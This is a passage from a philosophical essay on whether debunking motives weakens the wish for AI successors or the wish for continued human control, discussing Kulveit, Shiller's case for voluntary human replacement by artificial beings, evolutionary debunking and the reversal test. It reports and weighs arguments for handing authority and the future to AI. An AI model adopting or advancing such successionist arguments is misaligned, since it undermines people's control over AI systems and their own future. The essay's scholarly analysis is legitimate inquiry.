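The two kinds of children may differ in whether they can suffer, though. A mother doesn't need a theory of consciousness to know that her daughter can suffer, but nobody yet knows whether an AI can. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that some possible AIs would be like humans in every way that matters morally. Such AIs would deserve similar moral consideration, and we would probably owe them extra duties because we created them. A maker could therefore, in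 principle, have something like a parent's reasons. But those reasons don't extend to giving either kind of child power over others. A mother's love explains why she wants her daughter to live and flourish, but not why she wants humans to run the government.

Faith in progress and attachment to the present can both lead people to judge a change without looking at its details. One person approves of AI successors because they are new, and another rejects them for the same reason. Attachment to the present would support human rule only while humans ruled. If AIs had governed for a century, the same feeling would make people want to keep them, and Laurin's studies of how people adjust to new policies suggest that some of this shift might happen within days. Attachment to the present is therefore clearly off-track as a guide to who should govern. Faith in progress is harder to dismiss, because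 technology has improved many lives.

Many defenders of human authorship aren't attached to the present, so such attachment can't explain their view. Andreessen wants rapid technological change with humans still in command. Kulveit thinks individual humans could become much wiser and more intelligent, and humanity as a whole even more so. He suggests doing that first and leaving any decision about a handover to those wiser humans.

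The remaining pair concerns beliefs about what people can affect. The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence, as gamblers do when they throw dice harder to get a high number. A fatalist may underestimate it. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* recommended being suspicious of stories that minimize human agency. Another replied that stories that exaggerate it are nearly as bad, since everyone has some influence but nobody has unlimited influence. This pair matches well, because either error could badly mislead someone about what a treaty or a safety team can achieve. Evidence can also correct both errors, whereas no experiment could show that a parent should prefer one kind of child.

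However, the illusion of control doesn't reliably lead people to oppose AI succession. An engineer who overestimates his control may build a dangerous system because he is sure he can keep it obedient. Someone who expects humans to lose control can still want them to stay in charge.

The need for control can also motivate people on either side. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, an essay on Hanson's criticisms, observes that in Yudkowsky's account of the danger, humans and AIs alike aspire to control the universe. The essay recommends taking seriously the wariness that civilization has built up about such ambitions. But a citizen who only wants to keep electing her government seems to want much less control than a builder who hopes that his successor will fill other galaxies with life.

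### Could someone write the same post about AI safety?

Relief from discomfort, the cause Kulveit emphasizes most, can also support either side. In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Richard Ngo argued that one could write a similar post about AI safety. Kulveit's warning about ideas that make people the hero would apply there too, since people who believe they are saving humanity from AI see themselves as heroes.

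Other comments suggest what such a post might contain. One reader wondered whether he found it comforting to believe that catastrophe was very likely, since further bad news would hurt less if things already looked hopeless, and he could stop worrying that his own failures would decide the fate of the universe. Another cited economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy worrying about AI partly because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. That commenter thought this was true of some people but didn't explain the views of most thoughtful ones, and said the same of Kulveit's account of successionists.

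Ngo thought that Kulveit should have answered his opponents' arguments first. He would have preferred three posts, or one in three parts. The first would explain how large systems of ideas spread, in terms that both sides could accept. The second would argue against successionism, and only the third would explain its spread. He saw Kulveit's post as a new weapon for the AI safety side in a fight where each side had already been psychologizing the other. He admitted to making a similar mistake in a post that used a critique of "wokeness" to introduce a general idea about power. He had become reluctant to send that post to people who might not share his politics.

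The order of the parts can affect how fairly readers judge an argument for succession, though it doesn't make the argument any better or worse. Someone who has just learned that a view serves its holders' vanity will probably listen to their reasons less patiently. A debunker also has to examine those reasons to find out whether people hold the view for good independent reasons.

Kulveit accepted part of this criticism. He said he had somewhat similar concerns about the "doom memeplex", the cluster of ideas about AI catastrophe, and had made notes on it but was not close to a draft. He had given it lower priority because others had already written about it for the same readers. He also said people get confused when he explains the theory without an example, though he agreed he could have used several.

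In the same reply, he said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". If that is true, it supports Ngo's worry more than Kulveit's project, because explanations that weaken true and false ideologies alike lower confidence through an off-track process. A successionist who felt less sure after reading the post would have to ask whether he had learned anything about succession, or whether a similar post about democracy would have shaken his belief in democracy just as much.

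A different commenter feared that explaining beliefs by the relief they bring would cast doubt on almost all beliefs. If people mostly believe what eases their discomfort rather than what reliable reasoning supports, then nobody should trust their own opinions, including the opinion that successionism is false. Kulveit answered that he wasn't making such a general claim. He said that people accept that they should stop at red lights because the rule is useful, and that religions spread partly because believers are taught to convert others. He singled out successionism because it doesn't help anyone predict observations, manipulate the physical world or solve coordination problems, so he thought its spread needed another explanation.

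This answers the charge that Kulveit's theory would undermine everything. But the belief that humans should stay in charge doesn't help anyone predict observations or manipulate the physical world either. It could help people coordinate, for instance on a law that only humans may hold public office, but a shared belief in AI rule could help them coordinate on the opposite law. By Kulveit's test, both beliefs need further explanation. He conceded that the ideas around AI risk are also a strange and interesting case.

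According to Kulveit, people with some competence in philosophy find clear mistakes in the arguments for successionism. He claims that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms he describes, which is roughly right, but there are exceptions. Philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could support artificial creatures with better lives. It starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Another exception is Nick Land, the philosopher whose enthusiasm for a future without humans came up earlier.

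Two exceptions are still close to zero, and Kulveit could say that Shiller's argument isn't among the forms he had in mind, since it doesn't rely on thermodynamics, inevitability or the idea that the strong should replace the weak. But it resembles another idea on his list, that AIs might have a higher moral standing than humans. Philosophers who defend AI rights, like Schwitzgebel and Garza, shouldn't count as further exceptions, because giving AIs rights doesn't require humans to disappear.

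The small number of philosophers who endorse AI succession is also weaker evidence against it than it sounds. Nobody seems to have polled philosophers on the question, and most have probably never written about it, so the lack of endorsements doesn't show that many have considered the idea and rejected it. And because philosophers are human, a successionist could attribute their opposition to species loyalty.

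### Three meanings of symmetry

The symmetry thesis is the claim that debunking weakens the wish for AI successors and the wish for human authorship alike. "Alike" could mean three things:

1. *The same tools apply.* We can ask the four questions for a debunker about either wish.
2. *The tools have equal force.* The answers come out the same for both sides, so each attitude loses the same share of its value as evidence.
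3. *The balance stays the same.* After critics have debunked both attitudes, AI succession seems as likely to be right as it did before.

It is hard to deny that the same debunking tools apply to the wish for humans to stay in charge, and Ngo's objection requires only that. Whether the tools work equally well against both wishes depends on facts about the people who hold each one, but even if they do, the balance between the two wishes can change.

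Suppose someone wants to know whether handing the future to AI would be right. First-order arguments alone leave her with odds of 1 to 3 in favour, or a probability of 25 percent. She then considers what other people think. She judges insiders' approval to be twice as likely if handing over is right as if it is wrong, so she multiplies the odds by 2. She judges the public's opposition to be four times as likely if handing over is wrong as if it is right, so she divides the odds by 4. These numbers are invented, and others would give different results.

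| Which attitude critics fully debunk | Odds in favour of handing over | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 14% |
| Both | 1/3 | 25% |
| Only insiders' approval | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 8% |
| Only the public's opposition | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 | 40% |

If critics fully debunk both attitudes, each ratio becomes 1. This treats the two sides equally, but the probability still rises from 14 to 25 percent. Opponents of handing over lose more because they had relied more on their attitude as evidence. The public's opposition had divided the odds by 4, while insiders' approval had only doubled them.

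Partial debunking can have the same effect. If an off-track cause accounts for half of each attitude, the earlier discount formula, with suitable values, might lower the public's ratio from 4 to about 1.9 and the insiders' from 2 to about 1.4. The probability would then be about 20 percent, again higher than at the start.

If both attitudes had been equally strong evidence, with a ratio of 2 each, they would have cancelled out, and the probability would have been 25 percent before and after the debunking. If the original ratios had been reversed, with 4 for insiders' approval and 2 for the public's opposition, debunking both would have lowered the probability from 40 percent to 25, weakening the case for AI successors.

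The change also depends on the first-order arguments. Someone who thinks those arguments make the odds only 1 to 99 would start at about 0.5 percent with the original ratios and end at 1 percent, so she would have little reason to care whether anyone debunked either attitude.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the groups formed their attitudes independently. If much of the public opposes AI successors only because enthusiastic insiders seem untrustworthy, that opposition is better evidence about the insiders than about succession, and a ratio of 4 would overstate its strength.

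It also assumes that debunking doesn't change the first-order odds. Those odds may depend on intuitions about value, such as the sense that human lives matter in an irreplaceable way. If a successionist showed that species loyalty had produced that intuition, the odds of 1 to 3 would have to change too. They might become even, which would make the probability 50 percent once critics had debunked both attitudes. If a critic of succession debunked the intuition that a universe full of happy machines would be just as good as one with people in it, the odds would move the other way.

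## Does debunking damage one side more than the other?

Debunking would do more damage to whichever side's view owes more to causes unrelated to whether it is correct. The wish for AI successors might seem easier to discredit because few people hold it and many of them profit from AI, because people in every culture seem to want the opposite, or because it concerns what should happen to others. Successionists can try to debunk the opposition with two arguments that philosophers developed for other disputes, one about evolution and one about bias towards the status quo.

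### A small group with something to gain

Several of the best-known people who welcome AI successors build AI or run companies that do, while most of their opponents have no comparable stake. So it seems fair to discount the enthusiasts' opinion more heavily, for the same reason that a judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case about it, however honest she is.

A successionist can reply that opponents of succession also have a stake, because they are human and might lose their work, their votes or their lives under AI rule. If having a stake in the outcome disqualifies someone from judging the question, then no human is qualified to judge it.

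A bias from the builders' interest would be easier to detect than a bias from the interest all humans share, though not necessarily larger. A survey can compare builders with people in other jobs, but there is no group without the shared human interest to survey. A chatbot wouldn't work as a comparison, because a company trained it on human writing and chose which answers to reward.

Human losses also matter whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose villagers oppose a dam that would flood their valley, and the engineers who would get the contract support it. A planner who distrusts both groups still has to count the loss of the villagers' houses. The engineers' fees count too, but they are small compared with the loss of a valley. An opponent of succession can argue that human lives likewise outweigh the fame that AI builders would gain. But a successionist who expects trillions of happy AIs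 will answer that their happiness is a far larger benefit, as if the dam would supply electricity to a whole continent. The two are then arguing about how much each side would gain or lose, and no longer about who is biased.

### Agreement between cultures

Probably few societies, if any, have hoped that another kind of creature would replace their grandchildren. Agreement between independent witnesses is usually good evidence. Suppose a culture is twice as likely to want human heirs if humans ought to inherit the future as it is if they ought not to. Ten cultures that arrived at the wish independently would multiply the odds that humans ought to inherit the future by 2^10, or 1,024. If a single cause produced the wish in all ten, they would provide no more evidence than one culture does, and none if that cause was off-track.

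A dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex makes fun of careless appeals to agreement. It concerns the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the convergence of moral opinion over the past few centuries is a sign of objective moral truth. One speaker suggests that ties must be the objectively correct fashion, because almost nobody used to wear them and now many people do. The other asks whether it would be stronger evidence if a dozen civilizations had independently taken up ties. The first replies that people already wear them in France, Russia, China and Nigeria. But the fashion spread to those countries by imitation, so they didn't each discover the merits of the tie.

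The wish for human heirs probably didn't spread that way, but it may have an older common cause in natural selection, which acted on the shared ancestors of all living people. Parfit made a similar point about the widespread preference for past pain over future pain. A successionist can therefore grant that nearly everyone wants human heirs and still deny that their agreement is good evidence.

The agreement across cultures is also more about human survival than human control. Most people want their descendants to live, but many religious believers think that God, rather than humanity, should direct history. They may object strongly to a machine that takes God's place without believing that humans are entitled to final authority. Even if this agreement were good evidence, it would count more against human extinction than against AI rule.

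More research could change this assessment. The agreement would be more convincing if people in very different societies heard the case for AI successors, discussed it, and rejected it for reasons that had little to do with their descendants.

### A wish about one's own future

Opponents of succession can argue that debunking damages the successionist's side more, because the wish for humans to stay in charge needed no justification to begin with. Most people who have that wish want to run their own lives, and tracing it to an odd cause does little to weaken their position. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation because hospitals remind her of an unhappy childhood, and the surgeon still may not operate. But a successionist judges that other people should make way, and so owes them reasons, just as a surgeon does who thinks that other people ought to have an operation. Tracing the successionist's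 judgment to an odd cause removes support that it needs.

This seems right as an argument about who may decide, but it doesn't show what would be good. Humanity may have the right to refuse AI rule and be worse off as a result, just as the patient may have the right to refuse an operation that would save her life. A successionist who argues only that a future of AIs would be better, and has no plan to impose one, can accept everything the opponent says about rights.

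The wish for human authorship also affects people who don't share it. Some of Faggella's guests would apparently rather leave the future to machines, but if humans keep control, those guests will have to live with that, as will people who aren't born yet. An opponent can say that a person who doesn't get the AI ruler he wanted loses much less than a person whom a successor displaces. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the size of two harms and doesn't depend on the psychology of either side.

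### Can evolution explain impartiality?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick couldn't choose between two principles that both seemed rational to him. They were egoism, the principle that each person should do what is best for himself, and universal benevolence, the principle that he should do what is best for everyone, because one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". Richard Sutton used much the same phrase when he invited Patel to step aside from being human. Sidgwick called the conflict the dualism of practical reason and despaired of resolving it.

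De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, claim that evolution resolves it in favour of impartiality. The philosopher Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, sets out their reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human values, and it rewarded survival and reproduction rather than moral truth. (This is Street's starting point.)
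2. If selection explains a value judgment, the judgment is unreliable unless it has other support.
3. Selection explains why people put themselves and their relatives first.
4. It doesn't explain universal benevolence, because people who cared as much about strangers as about themselves would tend to leave fewer descendants.
5. People must therefore have reached universal benevolence by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it came as a package, and the same ability lets people do advanced mathematics and recognize moral truths.
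6. Universal benevolence therefore keeps its support, while egoism loses it.

A successionist can extend this argument to AI. Preferring human heirs because they are human is a form of partiality, so evolution explains the preference and it should carry no weight. Under universal benevolence, if an AI could enjoy its life, its enjoyment would matter as much as ours. If a civilization of AIs would contain more happiness than a human one, an impartial judge would prefer the AIs.

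The extension runs into trouble because evolution doesn't explain loyalty to the whole human species very well. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek say they would expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, one's relatives, people one can cooperate with, and the members of a small group of perhaps 200, but not for strangers beyond that. They recall the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he wouldn't lay down his life for his brother but would do so for two brothers or eight cousins. A brother shares on average half of one's genes and a first cousin an eighth, so in this calculation two brothers or eight cousins count for as much as oneself, and strangers on another continent count for nothing.

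Someone who hopes that all of humanity will flourish, including people born a thousand years from now, therefore has a concern that selection wouldn't directly favour. By de Lazari-Radek and Singer's method, this concern might be partly due to reason. A successionist could answer that it is only family feeling, which education has extended to the whole species. But universal benevolence may be the same feeling extended further. Crisp (2016) suggests this in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, describing universal benevolence as an extension of the concern for others that evolution would produce.

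Crisp's main objection is that egoism and universal benevolence are equally vulnerable to debunking, because evolution would lead us to expect favouritism towards relatives, which neither principle recommends. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that egoism is closer to what selection favours, since looking after oneself usually helps a person leave descendants and sacrificing one's own interests for strangers usually doesn't. The reply is reasonable, but the successionist's argument doesn't depend on it, because the wish for one's own descendants to inherit the world is much closer to favouritism towards relatives than egoism is.

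Another critic, Brad Hooker, suggested that evolution can't readily explain the judgment that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that universal benevolence already implies this, because the benefit is larger. If Hooker meant that the old relative should also come before a stranger who would benefit even more, they suspect a different off-track cause. People learn morality mostly from their parents, who have an interest in teaching their children to favour them. A successionist could say the same about a childless woman of seventy who hopes that humanity will go on. She has no descendants to protect, but her parents may have taught her to care about humanity's survival.

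An ingenious debunker can find a cause like this for almost any judgment. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, observes that people's opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match suspiciously well the moral views they already held. He recommends distrusting confident claims that evolution can't explain something as much as speculative stories about how it did.

Hauskeller objects that reaching a principle by reasoning doesn't show that it is true. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of an ability that evolved for other purposes, that explains the belief whether or not the principle is true. People see faces in clouds because they are good at recognizing faces, but the clouds don't have faces. Singer and de Lazari-Radek now describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

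Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has moved some way towards them. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings give up things of value for no reason. On the other, they give up their own good for the sake of others and don't care whose good it is. He now doubts the rationality of the first group more than that of the second. He admits that evolution has made people both benevolent and self-interested, so he decides the matter by a judgment about value.

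But his conclusion is too weak to justify replacing anybody. He says only that there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness *other things being equal*, and he allows that rights or partiality to friends and relatives might outweigh it. He also doubts de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism all converge on universal benevolence. Much of their morality concerns people's particular roles or what they owe one another in return. An egoist could equally point out that these traditions generally accept some self-love.

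### What would the successors' happiness be worth?

Kahane's main reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer would work even if all six of their steps were sound. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is empty without such an account. They would naturally begin with the belief that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but Kahane thinks this is the easiest belief to explain by evolution. He quotes Street, who asks us to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking.

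De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma. If evolutionary debunking discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. If they find a way to defend the belief about suffering, other people can defend partiality in the same way. Kahane considers several defences:

- *Reflection confirms that pain is bad.* Many people say that reflection also confirms that they should put their own children first.
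- *We may rely on our deepest convictions.* Some philosophers think we have to, because nobody could show that eyesight or mathematics was reliable without trusting some perceptions or some mathematics. But partiality to one's family is also among people's deepest convictions.
- *Anyone who touches a hot stove can tell directly that pain is bad.* Kahane replies that she can tell that she is in pain and what it is like. It is less clear how she could observe an objective truth about value, and evolution would have made her believe that pain is bad in any case.

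Kahane adds that selection could only have favoured partiality together with ordinary beliefs about pain, pleasure and death, because an animal that put its own good first but thought its good lay in being injured wouldn't have lived long. Anyone who explains partiality by selection therefore has to explain those beliefs the same way.

This damages the extension to AI as much as the original argument. A successionist who says an AI civilization would be better has to say in what way. If he means it would be happier, he relies on the belief that happiness is good, which is as suspect on evolutionary grounds as the preference for human heirs.

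The successionist could look for a kind of good that evolution doesn't explain so easily. Kahane gives the example of a life spent in ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. AIs might be very good at that. But few people would give up the future for it, and the successionist would also have to tell them that their suffering while humanity was being replaced didn't matter. He also couldn't be confident that this ideal was less open to debunking than the others, since Kahane points out that further research might find that it too has a cause that doesn't track the truth.

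Kahane's reply shows that a successionist can't use evolution to dismiss the preference for humans and then rely on the happiness of AIs. It doesn't show that the preference is right. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, goes further and argues that benevolence is also open to debunking, and that debunking is irrelevant to the choice between benevolence and egoism.

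### More AI authority, less, or exactly this much?

People might also oppose AI rule because they are used to human rule. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups were asked to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they had, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper and less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose what they had, and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service.

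Bostrom and Ord considered technology that would make people more intelligent. Many who think this would do more harm than good also think making people less intelligent would be harmful. They must believe the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. But a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we happened to be at one. People who reject both changes should therefore explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer it because it is the present level.

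The same test works for the amount of authority that people give to AI:

1. Would it be bad to give AI more authority than it has now? Suppose an opponent says yes.
2. Would it be good to give it less? That might mean, for example, that banks stopped using AI to detect fraud.
3. If she says yes, she passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel, a critic of genetic enhancement, may pass their version because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.
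4. If she says no, why is the present level best?

Some people would find the last question embarrassing. Companies, governments and individuals reached the present level through many separate decisions, and it keeps rising. Someone who opposes each increase beforehand but defends the new level a year later has probably just got used to it, like the people in Laurin's studies.

But someone can want humans to stay in charge without wanting to keep AI's share of authority at its present level. She might welcome much more AI in medicine and object only to AI having the last word. To see why she can pass the test, suppose we could measure AI's share of authority from 0 to 100, that it is now at 20, and that the best level is 35. Let the goodness of any level *x* be −(*x* − 35)², so the best possible score is 0.

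| AI's share of authority | Goodness |
|---|---|
| 10 | −625 |
| 20 (now) | −225 |
| 30 | −25 |
| 100 | −4,225 |

In this invented example, she would be right to reject both a cut to 10 and a handover of everything, even though the present level isn't the best one. She would be wrong only if she also rejected 30. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore counts against opposing the next small step, but counts very little against opposing AI succession.

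Someone may have good reasons to defend the present level, such as what Bostrom and Ord call *transition costs*. Their example is the metric system, which the United States might be right not to adopt even though it is better. If AI took over much of government, officials would have to retrain and legislatures would have to rewrite many laws. But this disruption would happen once, and the benefits of better government could last for centuries, so it justifies keeping the present level only if AI would govern slightly better at most.

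*Risk* is a more serious reason, since giving AI more authority might make government somewhat better or go disastrously wrong. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because results may also turn out better than anyone imagined. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could never have foreseen poetry or humour. But the example suits human enhancement better than AI succession, because the australopithecines would have enjoyed these benefits themselves, while humans who made way for AI would leave the benefits to others.

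Whether that matters depends partly on whether one accepts what Bostrom and Ord call person-affecting ethics. On this view, people should benefit those who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general reason to create new beings just because those beings would have good lives. Someone who accepts this can reject AI successors without being biased towards the present, because the successors' happiness gives her no reason to make them. Others may reject the view and think she is ignoring an enormous good, and a test for status quo bias can't show who is right.

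*Irreversibility* gives another reason to treat increases and decreases in AI's authority differently. Suppose a handover to AI has an even chance of being worth +100 or −100. If it is permanent, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. If people could take power back after losing only 10, its expected value would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. A cautious person might therefore refuse a permanent handover but accept the same arrangement on trial. She can be more relaxed about cutting AI's authority, because that is usually easy to undo. But irreversibility doesn't justify refusing small increases that people could easily take back.

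Bostrom and Ord also offer a Double Reversal Test, meant to account for transition costs and risk. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. If nobody would pour poison back into the water to prevent this, there is a strong case that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place.

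Suppose, similarly, that power cuts disable half of the AI systems that schedule hospital appointments, and the hospitals let the remaining systems make more of the decisions. When the power returns, AI has more authority than it had before the cuts. If patients are getting their appointments on time, probably few people would want to reduce that authority. But if the systems commanded soldiers, many people would want to return AI's authority to its original level. Someone who answers differently in the two cases is paying attention to what the AI controls, which we wouldn't expect if she simply disliked change.

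Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord admit that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of favouring whatever is new, but the test is also poorly suited to detecting that bias. A successionist who wants AI to have all authority can't want it to have more, so nobody can ask him why both more and less would be worse. His view is therefore harder to test, which isn't evidence that he is unbiased.

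### If debunking reaches every value

Kahane's dilemma suggests that debunking favours neither side. The cases for AI successors and for human authorship both need judgments about value. The first may assume that happiness is good or that intelligence ought to spread, and the second that people should govern themselves or that human lives are irreplaceable. Evolution, upbringing and culture helped to produce all these judgments, and may be off-track causes of every one. This is why Kahane doubted in 2011 that anyone could debunk only some values. A debunker who exempts his own values has to say why, and his opponents can probably give the same reason for exempting theirs.

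This doesn't mean that everyone can go back to arguing as before. De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought that if every theory of well-being were open to debunking, people would still have whatever other reasons they already had for preferring one theory. Kahane disagrees, and asks us to imagine followers of a cult who argue about what makes their leader so great, then discover that they all admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They shouldn't resume the argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great at all.

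If debunking discredited every value, direct arguments about AI succession would fail too, because nobody could trust their premises about what is good. Very few people will accept that. To avoid it, they can give up realism about value, as Street does, or deny that an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a value judgment. Both options protect the values on each side of the debate from debunking.

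More limited causes, such as a builder's vanity or a listener's discomfort at a vivid description of the future, don't have this problem, and they may well affect one side more than the other. The better-documented causes so far, species loyalty and attachment to the status quo, are on the human side, although few of the experiments concerned AI. But psychologists have studied attachment to the status quo for decades and have had very little time to study successionists, so the difference in evidence reflects what they have studied more than which side is more biased.

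If we had a complete and accurate history of how everyone came to their opinion about AI succession, we could settle the disagreements about evidence, such as how far money and fame had influenced the builders, whether the wish for human heirs has one origin or many, and how many people oppose AI rule only because they are used to human rule. We would still have to answer the moral questions, such as whether people's right to run their own lives outweighs a greater good for others, whether kinship is a good reason to favour someone, and whether the happiness of possible AIs is a reason to create them.

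People often present moral claims of this kind as findings about bias. When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, he seemed to be pointing out a prejudice. But favouring humans is a prejudice only if being human is no reason to favour someone, and the two men disagreed about whether it is.

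## Which arguments for and against AI succession survive?

An argument survives debunking if its premises have support that doesn't depend on a suspect motive. It may still be a bad argument, and most of the well-known arguments about AI succession have weaknesses unrelated to anyone's psychology.

### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

The most careful case for succession is Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). Shiller argues roughly as follows:

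- People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
- They will be able to leave out human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires, so artificial lives could go much better than ours.
- The same land, energy and raw materials would support more well-being if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
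- Humanity could come to an end at comparatively little cost to the people alive at the time.
- We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
- Conclusion: we should let our species die out and devote its resources to artificial beings.

Shiller proposes that humans have artificial children instead of biological ones, or make each human generation much smaller than the last, without killing or coercing anyone. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

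Shiller derives his moral principle from one that most people already accept, that we shouldn't ruin the future for a small gain of our own. Climate policy affects which people meet and when they have children, so someone born into a hotter world in 2150 would probably never have existed under a different policy. She can't complain that pollution made her worse off. If pollution was wrong anyway, the reason must be that other people could have had better lives in her place. Shiller thinks it follows that we should raise the quality of future lives as well as avoid lowering it. He adds that nearly every policy helps some future people and harms others, so if only the harms counted, almost no policy would be permissible.

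That last point shows that benefits count for something, but they might still count for less than harms. If harms count double, a policy has to do more than twice as much good as harm. One that did 10 units of good and 3 of harm would still be acceptable, because 10 is more than 6. Replacement might be acceptable too, since Shiller hopes it would lead to a perpetual utopia.

The claim that people would lose little through extinction is harder to defend. Many people hope for grandchildren and would feel their lives had lost much of their point without them. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But people could have artificial offspring alongside human ones, and a woman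 who longs for human grandchildren would still have none under Shiller's plan. Evolution may explain her longing, but that doesn't make her loss any smaller, so attachments like hers still count as evidence of how much people would lose.

Voluntary extinction would also require nearly everyone to take part. If 99 percent of people chose artificial children and the other 1 percent, about 80 million people, kept having human ones, humanity would survive. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to make that choice.

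His premises also don't clearly support complete extinction, and they make a better case for sharing the world with artificial beings than for leaving it to them. Suppose a human life uses 10 units of resources and contains 5 units of well-being, while an artificial life uses 1 and contains 9. With 1,000 units of resources, the world could support 100 humans with a total well-being of 500, or 1,000 artificial beings with a total of 9,000. If humans kept a tenth of the resources, there would be 10 humans and 900 artificial beings, with a total of 8,150, or about 91 percent of the maximum. Shiller allows that a token number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity, but on these invented figures the world could keep well more than a token number and lose little total well-being.

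### What if the author wanted to be famous?

Nothing suggests that prestige motivated Shiller, but suppose it did. The premise most at risk would be that humanity can go at little cost, because it depends on his judgment that nothing about humans is worth keeping at the price. He considers three reasons for keeping them:

- *Imperfections give human lives depth.* Shiller replies that people could design artificial beings with whatever imperfections make a life better. Like Bostrom and Ord, he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the best amount.
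- *Technology could perfect humans instead.* He expects it to be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Humans would also still need food and a great deal of space.
- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* He thinks artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do.

Before he answers these objections, he says he doesn't believe anyone can find a weighty justification for wanting human beings always to be around. This is partly a report on his own search. If he stood to become famous for a shocking conclusion, he would have a motive to stop searching early, and his failure to find a good reason would be weak evidence that there isn't one. The premise would then lose whatever support it drew from his word.

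Suspect motives wouldn't make Shiller's conclusion false, though, and a reader can look for support for his premises herself. A retired nurse who has never worked in AI, and will get no credit for anything it does, could think through the climate example and ask whether humans have anything valuable that artificial beings would lack. If she finds good support for every premise, Shiller's motives no longer matter, just as mathematicians can accept a vain colleague's proof once they have checked each line. She isn't neutral, since she is human, but that should bias her against the argument, so her agreement would carry more weight.

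No one can yet check some of the premises. We don't know whether machines can be conscious, or whether developers can keep human vices out of systems that learn from human writing. If the nurse accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument, she learns only what follows from them. Shiller says readers who can't accept his conclusion may take the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

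### Is it prejudice to favour humans?

Shiller also does some debunking himself, attributing resistance to his conclusion to our attachment to our own existence, which he says biases us in favour of our own sex, race or species. Larry Page makes a similar point with his charge of speciesism. Put as an argument, the charge is that species membership is no reason to favour anyone, and that a conscious AI could have everything else that matters about a person, so it would be wrong to prefer humans to such an AI.

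Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't support succession. If humans and AIs count equally, an impartial judge has no more reason to replace humans with AIs than to do the reverse. Page would need a further premise, such as Shiller's claim that artificial lives would be better.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander answers the charge of speciesism by imagining a fleet of more advanced, presumably conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. Alexander doesn't think this is speciesist, just as it wouldn't have been racist for Native Americans to want to stop English colonists from wiping them out. He appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on species, so peaceful, conscious robots could claim the same rights if humans attacked their planet. A person can therefore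 resist violent replacement without being partial to humans.

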